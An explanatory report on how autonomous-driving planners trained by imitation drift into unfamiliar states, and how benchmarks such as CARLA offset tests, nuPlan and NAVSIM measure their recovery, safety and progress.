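# Scoring autonomous driving planners on recovery from off-distribution states

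## Why planners drift into states they were not trained on

The planner is the component of a self-driving car that decides where the car goes next. It usually outputs a path, a series of positions for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. An end-to-end planner works directly from sensor data, without separate hand-built stages for finding lanes or other cars. Researchers call the car that the planner controls the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from surrounding traffic. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up, in which the planner receives images from several cameras, the ego vehicle's speed and recent motion, and a command (left, straight or right), and returns a four-second path.

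Many planners learn by imitation. Engineers record people driving, pair the sensor data from each moment with the driver's next action, and train a network to predict the action from the data. The simplest version, ordinary supervised learning on these pairs, is called behaviour cloning. According to *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), behaviour cloning is appealing because it can use data from whole fleets of human-driven cars, needs little labelling, and trains offline, so bad decisions during training don't hurt anyone.

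Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane and point along it, so the recordings used to train planners contain hardly any examples of a car half a metre too far right and pointing towards the kerb. That car is in an off-distribution state, meaning a position, heading, speed or recent motion that is rare or absent in the planner's training data. Recovery means returning from such a state to safe, lawful driving without causing a collision or leaving the road.

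Open-loop tests on recorded drives can't detect poor recovery, because every decision starts from a position that a human driver chose, so the planner never has anything to recover from. The tester gives the planner a recorded moment, scores the path it proposes against the recorded data, and goes on to the next recorded moment. Even if the planner proposes a swerve into a ditch, the next image comes from where the human driver was. In closed-loop tests, the planner's actions move a simulated car, and the next observation comes from the car's new position. Open-loop tests are quicker to run because all the moments can be processed in parallel. Closed-loop tests have to run in sequence, usually at ten or more steps per second, and need a simulator that can produce believable sensor data.

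### How a small error grows

Suppose an ego vehicle roughly 1.9 m wide is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, with 0.8 m between its side and the lane line. A small planner mistake leaves it pointing 2 degrees to the right of the road. It now moves sideways at 10 × sin 2°, or about 0.35 m/s, and reaches the line after about 2.3 s if nothing changes.

A human would correct this almost without noticing, but the planner's next decision is slightly less reliable because the view from 0.35 m off centre at a 2-degree angle looks slightly unlike its training images. Suppose that after one second the planner adds another 2 degrees in the same direction. The sideways speed doubles to 0.70 m/s, and the car reaches the line about 1.6 s after the first mistake. By then the camera shows a view that may not be in the recordings at all. This is compounding error, in which each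 mistake moves the car to a place where the next mistake is more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard statement of how bad this can get, using a theorem that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let a drive consist of T decisions. Let ε be the probability that the planner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Each decision carries a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of the drive. Then

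J(planner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

As long as the planner matches the expert at every step, it stays in states the expert visits, where its error rate is ε. The chance of at least one mismatch over T steps is therefore at most Tε. After the first mismatch there is no guarantee, and in the worst case the planner incurs the full cost of 1 at each remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives the extra term.

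At ten decisions a second, a 20-second drive has 200 decisions. With one mismatch per 10,000 decisions, the extra cost is at most 4. Doubling the length of the drive raises this limit to 16, because the limit grows with the square of the number of decisions. If a mistake had no effect on later decisions, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.02 for the shorter drive and 0.04 for the longer one.

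The bound needs few assumptions: costs stay within a fixed range, and ε is the error on the expert's own states. It is so pessimistic because it assumes nothing about the planner's behaviour after the first mistake. Ross and colleagues note that it is nevertheless tight, since in some constructed problems the extra cost does grow with T². Ordinary roads are less severe than these problems, and a planner that can partly recover will do better than the worst case. Counting mismatches also suits steering poorly, because no planner reproduces the human's angle exactly. The theorem is therefore a poor way to predict crash rates, but it does explain why a tiny error on recorded data gives no assurance about a long drive.

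A second theorem in the same paper gives a much better limit under two conditions. First, the error ε must be measured on the states that the planner itself visits. Second, a single wrong action must never add more than some amount u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. The value of u is small if the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one mistake ruins the rest of the run, which makes this limit no better than the first. For a car, u is small in an empty lane with a wide shoulder and large beside a parked lorry.

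### DAgger

The better limit depends on knowing the right action in the states the planner reaches. Ross and colleagues obtain this information with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy to imitate the expert. That policy then drives while the algorithm records the states it reaches, including the bad ones, and the expert supplies the correct action for each. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined dataset, and repeats the cycle. In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the driving decisions so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations a better one would never encounter.

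After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to meet the linear bound up to a constant. The proof requires the loss to be strongly convex, which is generally not the case when training deep networks.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, where a driving error ends in a fall. A linear controller steered the kart at a fixed speed using a shrunken game image, and a human supplied the correct steering. When the controller learned only from the human's own laps, more laps brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no mistakes to recover from. With DAgger, at one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the controller trained only on the expert's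 own play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no example of what to do when already touching one.

DAgger is hard to apply to real traffic. It needs an expert who can say what to do in states that arise after the recording has ended, and Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shift & Drift* that no such expert is available for recorded real-world datasets. Collecting the expert's answers on the road would be dangerous, because a half-trained planner would have to steer a real car into such states, for example towards a kerb.

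### Training on shifted camera views

Long before the theorem, engineers had an easier remedy, which was to generate off-course views and calculate the correct steering from geometry. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes the 1988 version, which learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes in many positions and orientations and drove the van along a 400-metre path through woodland at half a metre per second. Pomerleau was already considering training on a human's live driving, and warned that the network would then need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

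By 1990 Pomerleau had built a network that learned to steer from camera images while a person drove. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the person drives at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes. Software shifts and rotates each image to make 14 more, simulating the view if the van were up to 1.25 m to either side or pointed up to 6 degrees off. Each new image gets a steering label that would bring the van back to the point the person was heading for. After this training, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

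NVIDIA took up the idea in 2016 with a much larger network and about 72 hours of recorded driving. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) state that human driving data alone "is not sufficient", because the car would slowly drift off the road. Their recording car had three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras provided off-centre views, and the team warped images to simulate the other shifts and all the rotations. They labelled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to the right position and heading in two seconds. They chose the size of the shifts at random, with a spread twice that of the deviations they had measured in human drivers.

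The team also built an early closed-loop test from recorded video. The network steered, a vehicle model computed the car's new position, and the simulator warped the next video frame to match. Whenever the car strayed more than 1 m from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and recorded a human intervention, which counted as six seconds of non-autonomous driving. Ten interventions in 600 seconds gave an autonomy score of 90%. On a typical real drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

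Learned recovery can be specific to the kinds of error in the training data. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later account from the same group, describes a network tested on a small wheeled robot before the team had a suitable car. The robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off. The training set contained sideways shifts but no rotations, and the team suspected that the robot could correct its position but not its heading. Adding rotated images fixed the problem. However, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a variant of ALVINN drove well after training with sideways shifts only, seven to each side in steps of 0.25 m. The amount of variety needed in the training data seems to depend on the vehicle and the task.

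Shifted views and DAgger both give the planner off-course states paired with the correct action. DAgger takes these states from the planner's own mistakes, while image-shifting systems draw them from a range an engineer chose. The formula these systems use to calculate the correct steering ignores whether another car occupies the space the ego vehicle is returning to. This hardly matters for lane-keeping but could matter in dense traffic.

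### Three meanings of "off-distribution"

The NVIDIA robot failed on an otherwise ordinary path because it was at an angle it had not learned to correct. This report is about unusual ego states like that one. People also use "off-distribution" for two other problems, and a planner that handles one of the three well can still handle another badly.

In an unusual scene, the surroundings are new but the car is driving normally. Canevaro and colleagues test planners on such scenes separately from cases where the car itself has been displaced. One track of their benchmark takes planners trained on North American and Singaporean traffic and runs them in four German cities and San Francisco, among many more pedestrians and cyclists. The other disturbs the car's controls, so the planner has to cope with the resulting displacement.

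Sensor input is unusual when glare, a different camera or an artificial rendering changes the image, even though the road and the car's position may be familiar. Pomerleau found that differences between real images and the synthetic ones used in ALVINN's first training method often led to poor driving. NVIDIA encountered changes in both scene and input while preparing a 2017 demonstration in Las Vegas. The team had collected its training data in rainy weather, and the car drove worse once the sun came out. Then the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. Retraining on the new conditions fixed both problems, and neither was a failure of recovery.

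A test can accidentally combine unfamiliar positions with unfamiliar images. NVIDIA's image warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, poles and trees. The distortion did little harm in training, but in a test, either the off-course position or the distorted image could explain a failure. Any test that shows a planner artificial off-course views has the same problem.

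### Causal confusion

Besides the compounding error that comes from missing examples, a planner can learn a wrong rule that the recordings do not contradict. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a cloned policy that mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause. In the paper's example, the camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking very well from that light, but on the road it then brakes only when the light is on, which happens only when it is already braking. If the dashboard is covered in the training images, the same network learns to use pedestrians as the cue instead.

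In real planners, the usual cause is reliance on the car's own speed. Recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so a car's current speed largely predicts its speed over the next few seconds. A planner that learns to hold its current speed therefore gets low training error but reacts too little to the road. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) calls this the inertia or copycat problem. Typically, the car ahead slows down and the planner brakes too late. Codevilla and colleagues found a similar problem with stationary cars in 2019. A car waiting at a red light nearly always stays still in the next instant, so their planner linked low speed with not accelerating, stopped too often and had trouble setting off again.

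In the recordings, keeping the current speed is usually right because a human chose it for good reasons. When the planner drives, its own earlier decisions determine the current speed. A bad choice becomes an input to the next decision, and a planner that has learned to copy its current speed will preserve the error. The same mechanism could affect steering. A planner that extrapolates its recent motion would continue a drift, because recent motion was almost always worth continuing in its training data.

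Open-loop scores hide this drift and can even reverse the order of two planners. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues for two driving networks in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, identical except that one also received the car's past positions. The network with history predicted held-out human driving better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, lower being better). But when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). It also had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though the spread on those figures is so wide that they are weak evidence on their own.

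Researchers disagree somewhat about how causal confusion relates to drift. De Haan and colleagues argue that it often causes the damage done by distribution shift, and they propose finding the true causes by questioning an expert or by letting candidate policies drive and comparing the results. Codevilla and colleagues hold that data augmentation can deal with the shift in practice, and they list causal confusion as a separate limitation. To address it, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. KE:SAI withholds the speed in the first of three training stages, so that the network learns to interpret the scene before it has a speed value to copy. The problem still needed attention in this 2026 training recipe, which suggests that it has persisted through several generations of planners.

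### Why distance from the recorded path cannot measure recovery

The traditional open-loop score is the average displacement error (ADE), which is the average distance between each point on the planned path and where the human driver's car was at the same moment. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong with this score. The human drove at 100 km/h. One plan stays in the lane and slows to 70 km/h, which is lawful and safe. Another keeps the speed and swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road.

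| Plan | ADE (lower is better) | Simplified NAVSIM score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 70 km/h, stay in lane | 18.75 m | 0.70 |
| Keep 100 km/h, swerve off the road | 0.90 m | 0.00 |

The swerve scores about twenty times better than the other plan on average displacement error (ADE). The other score, from a simplified version of NAVSIM, ranks the swerve lower, which is the sensible order. NAVSIM is a benchmark that simulates the planned path for a few seconds and checks safety, comfort and progress.

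At 70 km/h the car falls 8.3 m further behind the recording every second, which gives an ADE of 18.75 m over a four-second path with a point every half second. ADE counts a metre along the lane the same as a metre across it. On a fast road, differences along the lane are large and often harmless, while an error of less than a metre across it can put the car in a ditch. The 2-degree heading error from earlier has an ADE of only about 0.8 m over four seconds, although the car crosses the lane line after 2.3 s.

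Average displacement error (ADE) would still be a poor measure of recovery if the planner started off course. The recorded car was on course throughout, so the recording contains no example of a good return. The plan closest to the recording is the one that returns to the human's path fastest, regardless of the effect on passengers or a car alongside. A planner that sensibly slows down while steering back gets a large error for slowing. ADE also rewards copycat planners because displacement measures, as Cao and colleagues point out, tend to favour trivial baselines and ones that rely on motion history. A usable recovery test therefore needs a car that is actually off course, whether through displacement, disturbed controls or artificial views, and a score that directly accounts for collisions, road edges and progress.

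## Starting a planner off course and measuring its return

The most direct way to test recovery is to place the ego vehicle off course in a simulator, hand control to the planner, and see whether the vehicle gets back on course. To score the result, the tester has to choose the starting deviation, the state the vehicle should return to, and how close to that state it must come. The tester also has to set a time limit, the minimum time the vehicle must stay on course, and which events count as failure, such as a collision. Different choices can produce different recovery rates for the same planner.

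### A protocol proposed for CARLA

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, proposes a test that makes most of these choices explicit. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with game-engine graphics. Kieto trained a small planner in it on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's own autopilot. Each start in the proposed test is defined relative to a point on the centre line of a lane. If that point has position (x₀, y₀) and the lane there runs in direction ψ₀, the car starts at

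x = x₀ − Δy sin ψ₀

y = y₀ + Δy cos ψ₀

ψ = ψ₀ + Δψ

Here Δy is the sideways offset (±1, ±2 or ±3 m) and Δψ is the heading offset (0, ±15 or ±30 degrees), which gives 30 combinations. When Δy and Δψ have the same sign, the car points away from its lane. The car has recovered if, within 5 s and without a collision, it comes within 0.5 m of the lane centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction and stays there for 1 s.

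Kieto has not run this test. The paper reports only that the author saw the planner leave the lane or the road during ordinary runs, steer back and continue along the route, with no other traffic present. Kieto calls this a qualitative observation and does not claim systematic recovery.

The observation is also hard to interpret. The training data contained no recovery demonstrations, but each drive began up to 0.25 m and 3 degrees off course, and Kieto suggests that the planner may have generalised from the autopilot's small corrections to larger deviations. However, the planner also receives a path of lane-centre points, which the software computes from the simulator's map and the car's true position. It can use these points to calculate how far off course it is without using the camera image.

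### Checking the numbers

The 0.5 m tolerance fits the size of a lane fairly well. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a paper on testing learned steering in CARLA, uses a lane 3.5 m wide and a car 2.164 m wide including mirrors. A centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m on each side. A car 0.5 m off centre and parallel to the lane is still inside it, with 17 cm to spare. If the car is about 4.7 m long and also points 5 degrees outwards, one front corner crosses the line by about 3 cm. A car that starts 1 m off centre, the smallest offset in the protocol, is already 33 cm over the line.

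The 1 s holding time is too short at low speed. Kieto's demonstrations have a target speed of 18 mph, or about 8 m/s. At this speed, a car crossing its lane at a constant angle of just under 5 degrees moves sideways at about 0.7 m/s and takes 1.4 s to cross the 1 m band around the centre line. It meets the criterion, then drives out the other side of the lane. A 3 s holding time would exclude this case, because the car would move about 2 m sideways.

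A car can also overshoot on its way back. Suppose it enters the band after 2 s, leaves it 0.4 s later, returns at 3.5 s and stays. Kieto's wording doesn't settle whether this is a recovery. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a definition that does, written in a logic for statements about signals over time:

R = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ

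Here φ means "the car is within tolerance". The formula requires φ to be false until some moment no later than α (U, "until") and then to stay true for a duration β (G, "always"). Kieto sets α to 5 s and β to 1 s. Only the first return counts, so the overshooting car fails because it first came back at 2 s but stayed within tolerance for only 0.4 s. The same car passes under a looser formula, F[0, α] G[0, β) φ, which accepts any return by the deadline that lasts long enough.

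The first-return rule heavily penalises a car that leaves the band by a few centimetres, while the looser rule doesn't penalise a swing into the next lane. A follow-up paper by Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022), *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses lane-keeping to show that returning quickly conflicts with staying in the band afterwards. Aggressive steering brings the car back sooner but tends to overshoot, while cautious steering takes longer but keeps the car in the band once it returns. Which is better depends on how much each aim matters. For a driving test, it seems sensible to accept a later return but forbid entering another lane on the way.

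The protocol also does not specify the starting speed. A car that starts from rest can turn its wheels before it moves, while a car travelling at 8 m/s and pointing 30 degrees outwards moves sideways out of its lane at 4 m/s. Kieto's planner receives the last five frames of sensor data, covering 0.25 s, and after a reset the software fills this history with copies of the first frame. If the car starts at speed, those copies wrongly show no motion. An early failure could then come from the impossible history rather than the offset. Disturbing the controls during a drive avoids this problem, because the frames record the car's real motion as it goes off course.

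### Recovery rate and time to recover

Kieto proposes reporting recovery rate and time to recover as functions of the offset. The resulting curve shows at what offset a planner stops recovering reliably, which an average over all starts would hide. Suppose one planner recovers from 90% of the 1 m starts, 80% of the 2 m starts and 10% of the 3 m starts, while another recovers from 60% at every distance. Both average 60%, but the first is fairly dependable up to 2 m, while the second often fails even after the small deviations most likely to occur on the road. The curve should also separate positive from negative headings, because a car already pointing back towards its lane has an easier task.

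Each point on the curve needs a fair number of runs. If a planner recovers in 10 runs out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true recovery rate still extends down to 69%. With 30 out of 30, it extends down to 88%. At 6 s a run, thirty runs for each of the 30 combinations would take only about an hour and a half of simulated driving. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) gives an example of such a result, though for a small line-following robot. The robot found its line again in 86.6% of 119 episodes (95% interval 79% to 92%), with a median time of 3.26 s.

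Times to recover are easy to misread, as a test by Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, shows. They studied cars that are skidding or spinning on an empty, straight lane. Their controllers know the car's exact state, so the test involves no cameras or traffic. The starts combine seven sideslip angles (the angle between where the car points and where it is going), seven rates of spin, two speeds and three headings, which makes 294. With n successes out of N starts, and T₁ to Tₙ as the times of the successful runs, they define

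recovery rate = n / N

mean recovery time = (T₁ + … + Tₙ) / n

The simplest controller tested, Stanley, steers according to the car's distance from the path and its heading error. The comparison also includes a controller that plans ahead using a model of the car, and learned controllers.

| Controller | Starts recovered (of 294) | Mean time over all its successes | Mean time on starts that Stanley also recovered |
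|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | 38 | 0.789 s | 0.789 s |
| Model-based planning | 43 | 0.813 s | 0.774 s |
| Learned, trained on recovery only | 94 | 0.450 s | 0.352 s |
| Learned, trained on racing and then recovery | 109 | 0.740 s | 0.347 s |

Averaged over all successful runs, the controller trained only on recovery is much faster than the one that raced first, but the two are equally fast on the starts that the Stanley controller could also handle. Part of the difference arises because the racing-trained controller recovers from more of the hard starts, which take longer and raise its average. The same thing happened on a real 1:10-scale car. From a start of medium difficulty, Stanley recovered in only 4 of 30 runs, with a median time of 0.455 s, while the racing-trained controller recovered in 28 of 29, with a median of 0.720 s.

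Ilie and colleagues therefore compare recovery times only on starts that both controllers recover from. Another solution is to plot the share of all runs that have recovered after 1 s, 2 s and so on. Failures then stay in the denominator, so a controller can't look fast by succeeding only on easy starts.

The overall rates depend heavily on the choice of starts. Ilie and colleagues widened the ranges of sideslip and spin until no controller recovered from the most extreme combinations, so the best rate of 37% means little by itself. They regard these figures as useful only for comparing controllers. Their definition of "recovered" is also questionable because it sets limits on seven quantities, including a heading error of 5 degrees and a spin of 10 degrees per second, but doesn't require the car to stay within them for any length of time. They argue that one moment within the limits is enough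 because the definition limits how fast the sideslip and spin are changing. But those two limits are so loose that a car can pass through half the permitted range of sideslip in a hundredth of a second and still count as recovered.

### Tests on curves and turns

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo ran an early offset test of a learned planner, *ChauffeurNet*, which they trained on about 60 days of recorded driving. Its input is a top-down drawing of the road, the route and nearby traffic, so they could create off-course examples without altering camera images. They moved the middle point of a recorded path by up to 0.5 m along each axis, rotated the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new point to the original end. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones in training to keep the planner from learning to swerve.

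For the recovery test, the team placed the car on the approach to a curve in 20 starting states that varied in speed, distance from the lane centre and heading error. They compared five variants of the planner.

| Variant | Training | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation, with the car's past motion hidden in half the examples | 0% |
| M1 | M0 plus the off-course examples | 50% |
| M2 | M1 plus penalties for collisions, leaving the road and similar errors | 50% |
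| M3 | M2 with half the weight on imitation | 100% |
| M4 | M2 with imitation switched off at random for half the examples | 100% |

M1 and M2 recovered from the slower half of the starts, so the off-course examples were enough to teach the planner to return when it had time. The added penalties did not change the recovery rate until the team also reduced the weight on imitation. The team believes the penalties then had more influence on what the planner learned, which is plausible but was not tested separately.

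Going from no recoveries to recovering every time is a large improvement for such a simple change in training. But the test used only 20 hand-made variations, and its description omits the offset sizes, tolerance and time limit, so readers can't compare the 100% with results from other protocols. Distance from the recorded path again ranked the models in the wrong order. On 10,000 ordinary examples, M0 stayed closer to the human's path than M4 did, although Bansal and colleagues found that M4 drove far better.

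More recent work suggests that a planner's ability to return from an imposed offset may not carry over to ordinary driving. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested planners on turns at junctions, including 99 turns in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. They ran each of these turns from eight starts. Two were undisturbed, at different distances from the junction, and the others had an offset of 0.5 m, 3 degrees or 1 m/s in either direction. They measured how much of each offset was left as the car approached the junction, which avoided having to set a tolerance. The heading and speed offsets were gone 10 m before the junction, while a fifth to a half of the sideways offset remained at its entry, depending on the planner. This measure doesn't show whether the car got back safely, so they also scored the turn itself.

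They then trained one planner further on examples in which they had pushed the car off its line at a junction. Afterwards it completed 23 of 27 turns that included such a push, against 14 for a version trained for equally long without the new examples. On turns without a push, where the only errors were its own, it did no better than that version in any of three simulators, and in HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower. The comparison rests on one training run of each version, but it is still a good reason not to treat a high recovery rate from imposed offsets as proof that a planner can correct its own errors.

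### Hard cases for the definition

If the car starts 1 m off centre and the planner brakes safely to a halt there, the car remains 33 cm over the line and fails Kieto's criterion. That is right for a test of recovery, since the car is still off course and may be blocking the next lane. But counting the stop as a crash would lose useful information. *AUTOAGENTO* (2026) describes a system that supervises an existing planner and takes over when it rejects the planner's path. The system prevented some collisions by stopping the car, because it could find no recovery manoeuvre that passed its safety check. Stopping may be the best choice in such a situation, so a tester should record safe stops as a separate outcome.

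Kieto's criterion can also count a failed recovery as a success. A car that stops 0.4 m from the lane centre and parallel to the lane counts as recovered after 1 s, even if it never moves again. Also requiring the car to resume its route would fix this. Gao and colleagues count a stalled car as a failed turn.

A return to the lane can also endanger someone else. Suppose the ego vehicle moves back into its lane at 8 m/s, 5 m ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s. If the simulated driver behind brakes immediately at 3.6 m/s², the cars just avoid touching, and a test that forbids only collisions records a recovery. A real driver who needs a second to react would hit the ego vehicle. Besides collisions, the tester could fail any return that leaves too short a time gap or forces another driver to brake hard.

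Replayed traffic can instead make a planner look worse than it is, because the recorded cars cannot brake for the ego vehicle. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot to city driving, gives an example. When the car stopped where the human had stopped but set off slightly late, the recorded car behind drove into it. For a test to be fair, a collision should count against the planner only if the planner caused it.

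Returning to the original lane is sometimes the wrong goal. In 3.5 m lanes, a car that starts 3 m to one side is only 0.5 m from the centre of the neighbouring lane. If both lanes run the same way, it may be safer to stay in the new lane and move back later, or not at all. Kieto's criterion refers to "the lane" and would fail this car if that means the original one. Accepting any lane would be worse, because the streets in Kieto's training towns have one lane in each direction, and a car 3 m to the wrong side is almost in the centre of the oncoming lane. The path input to Kieto's planner could even guide the car there, because the path begins at the lane point nearest to the car.

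A better target is any lane where the car may legally travel in its current direction and from which it can still complete its route. The test should also let the planner choose its path there. The system in *AUTOAGENTO* can drive around an obstacle or reverse to make room for a turn, and both moves may take the car further from the lane centre before it returns. Such manoeuvres may need more than 5 s, so a tester who allows them should also extend the deadline. *Lao Siji* uses a similarly flexible target in training. It takes only the car's sideways position within the lane from the human recording, because once the car is somewhere the human never was, the recording describes a different place and a different moment in the traffic.

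### Starts from which no planner could recover

No planner can recover from some starts. For example, a car might start 3 m to the right of its lane centre, pointing 30 degrees further right, with a wall 6.5 m from the lane centre. At 14 m/s (50 km/h) it moves towards the wall at 7 m/s. Tyres on a dry road can slow or turn a car at about 8 m/s², so it needs at least 7²/(2 × 8), or about 3.1 m, to stop moving sideways. That would put the middle of the car about 6.1 m from the lane centre and its side at least another metre out, so it hits the wall. At 8 m/s the same calculation gives 1 m, which leaves room to turn back. If a test includes many unrecoverable starts, all planners score badly and the differences between their scores shrink.

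Bansal and colleagues had this difficulty in another test, in which the planner had to pass a parked car from various starting speeds. M4 collided in 10% of the cases, but Bansal and colleagues did not treat this as an absolute measure of its ability, because they had no perfect driver to show which collisions were avoidable.

A reference planner can partly fill that gap. The tester runs it from every start, ideally giving it the true positions of all objects, and keeps the starts from which it recovers. A success proves that recovery was possible, but a failure doesn't prove it was impossible, because a better planner might have recovered. Ilie and colleagues used Stanley as their reference, but only to divide the starts into easier and harder ones. Discarding every start from which Stanley failed to recover would have removed 256 of the 294, including 72 from which their best controller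 recovered. Using several strong reference planners is therefore better than using one, because a start can be kept if any of them recovers.

A reachability check tests whether any sequence of steering, braking and acceleration could bring the car to the target in time without hitting anything. The wall calculation above is a very simple version. A fuller one uses a model of the car to search the paths it could physically take, with assumptions about how other road users will move. The model should overestimate the car's abilities, with good grip and instant steering. If the modelled car cannot get back, a real one can't either, and the tester can safely exclude the start. Finding a path with this model doesn't show that a real car could follow it. Ilie and colleagues point out that no formula is known for the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, even in their problem of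 a single car on an empty, straight lane.

The two methods work well together. The tester can score planners on starts from which at least one reference planner recovered, exclude those that the reachability check rules out, and report the undecided starts separately. The tester should fix the list of starts before running the planner under test. Gao and colleagues instead remove a turn from a planner's score when the run ends in an event the planner did not cause, such as a collision that is another car's fault. This is fair to the planner in that run, but two planners can end up scored on different sets of turns. The excluded starts are still worth running, because a planner that brakes hard before an unavoidable impact does less harm than one that hits at full speed.

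## How driving scores combine safety, progress and comfort

A recovery rate counts each run as a success or a failure. Most driving benchmarks give each run a score between 0 and 1, because testers also care whether the car avoided collisions, obeyed traffic rules, made progress and gave its passengers a comfortable ride. How a score combines these criteria determines which mistakes a planner can offset by doing well on other criteria.

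A plain average lets a planner make up for any mistake. With four equally weighted criteria, a planner that runs into a pedestrian but does everything else perfectly scores 0.75. Multiplying all the criteria together has the opposite fault, since one sharp touch of the brakes could then cost as much as hitting the pedestrian. The main benchmarks therefore multiply the criteria that their designers consider essential and average the rest:

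score = (product of the gates) × (weighted average of the subscores)

A gate is a criterion whose result multiplies the whole score, so failing it reduces the score sharply or to zero. A weighted subscore is averaged with other subscores, so good results elsewhere can offset a loss on it.

### The closed-loop score of nuPlan

nuPlan is a dataset and closed-loop simulator built on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Planners in its closed-loop tests normally receive a map and the positions of other road users, not camera images. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, define its closed-loop score (CLS) with four gates and four weighted subscores:

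CLS = NC × DAC × DDC × MP × (5·TTC + 5·P + 4·SL + 2·C) / 16

Their printed formula omits the division by 16, but they describe the second part as an average, and without the division a perfect run would score 16. The terms are:

- NC, no at-fault collision (0, ½ or 1). One collision with an object such as a traffic cone gives ½. A collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian gives 0, and so do several collisions with objects. The planner is not at fault if another car hits it from behind or while it is standing still.
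- DAC, drivable area compliance (0 or 1). The car must stay on surfaces where it may drive.
- DDC, driving direction compliance (0, ½ or 1). Driving more than 2 m against oncoming traffic within one second gives ½, and more than 6 m gives 0.
- MP, making progress (0 or 1). The car must cover at least a minimum share of the route.
- TTC, time to collision (0 or 1, weight 5). This is the time until the car would hit something if both kept their present speed and heading, and it must stay above a limit.
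- P, progress (0 to 1, weight 5). This is the distance along the route as a share of what the human driver covered.
- SL, speed limit compliance (0 to 1, weight 4). The value falls with the size and duration of any speeding.
- C, comfort (0 or 1, weight 2). Acceleration, turning rate and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) must stay within bounds taken from human driving.

The weights determine how the criteria trade off against each other. Failing the time-to-collision check lowers the average by 5/16, as much as making no progress. An uncomfortable ride lowers it by 2/16, the same as losing 40% of the progress. Karnchanachari and colleagues tuned the scheme by hand and call it an initial proposal. They acknowledge that it rewards conservative driving, and that a planner that only avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that tries to drive like a person.

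The making-progress gate limits this bias. A car that never moves passes the other three gates and gets full marks for time to collision, speed and comfort, so it would score 11/16, or 0.69, without the gate, but scores 0 with it.

### From PDMS to EPDMS

The scores in NAVSIM grew out of a planner. PDM-Closed, which won the 2023 nuPlan competition, proposes several paths along the lane at different speeds and sideways offsets, simulates each one and drives the one with the best score. It uses rules rather than a learned network, and it knows the true positions of objects. NAVSIM took over its scoring function as a benchmark for planners that work from sensor data, under the name Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

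PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The simulator follows the planner's four-second path with a standard steering controller and a simple model of the car, and it checks the result ten times per simulated second. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, describes a collision gate much like nuPlan's and a drivable-area gate that a car fails if any of its corners leaves the permitted surface. Time to collision must stay above 0.9 s, and comfort uses nuPlan's thresholds.

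Unlike nuPlan's version, ego progress (EP) compares the car with a planner instead of a person. PDM-Closed searches for the furthest distance the car could safely cover, and EP is the share of that distance the tested planner achieves, with a maximum of 1. On NAVSIM's training scenes, human drivers average 0.88 for EP and almost exactly 1 for everything else, which gives them a PDMS of 94.9 out of 100. A planner can therefore beat the human score just by driving further in four seconds.

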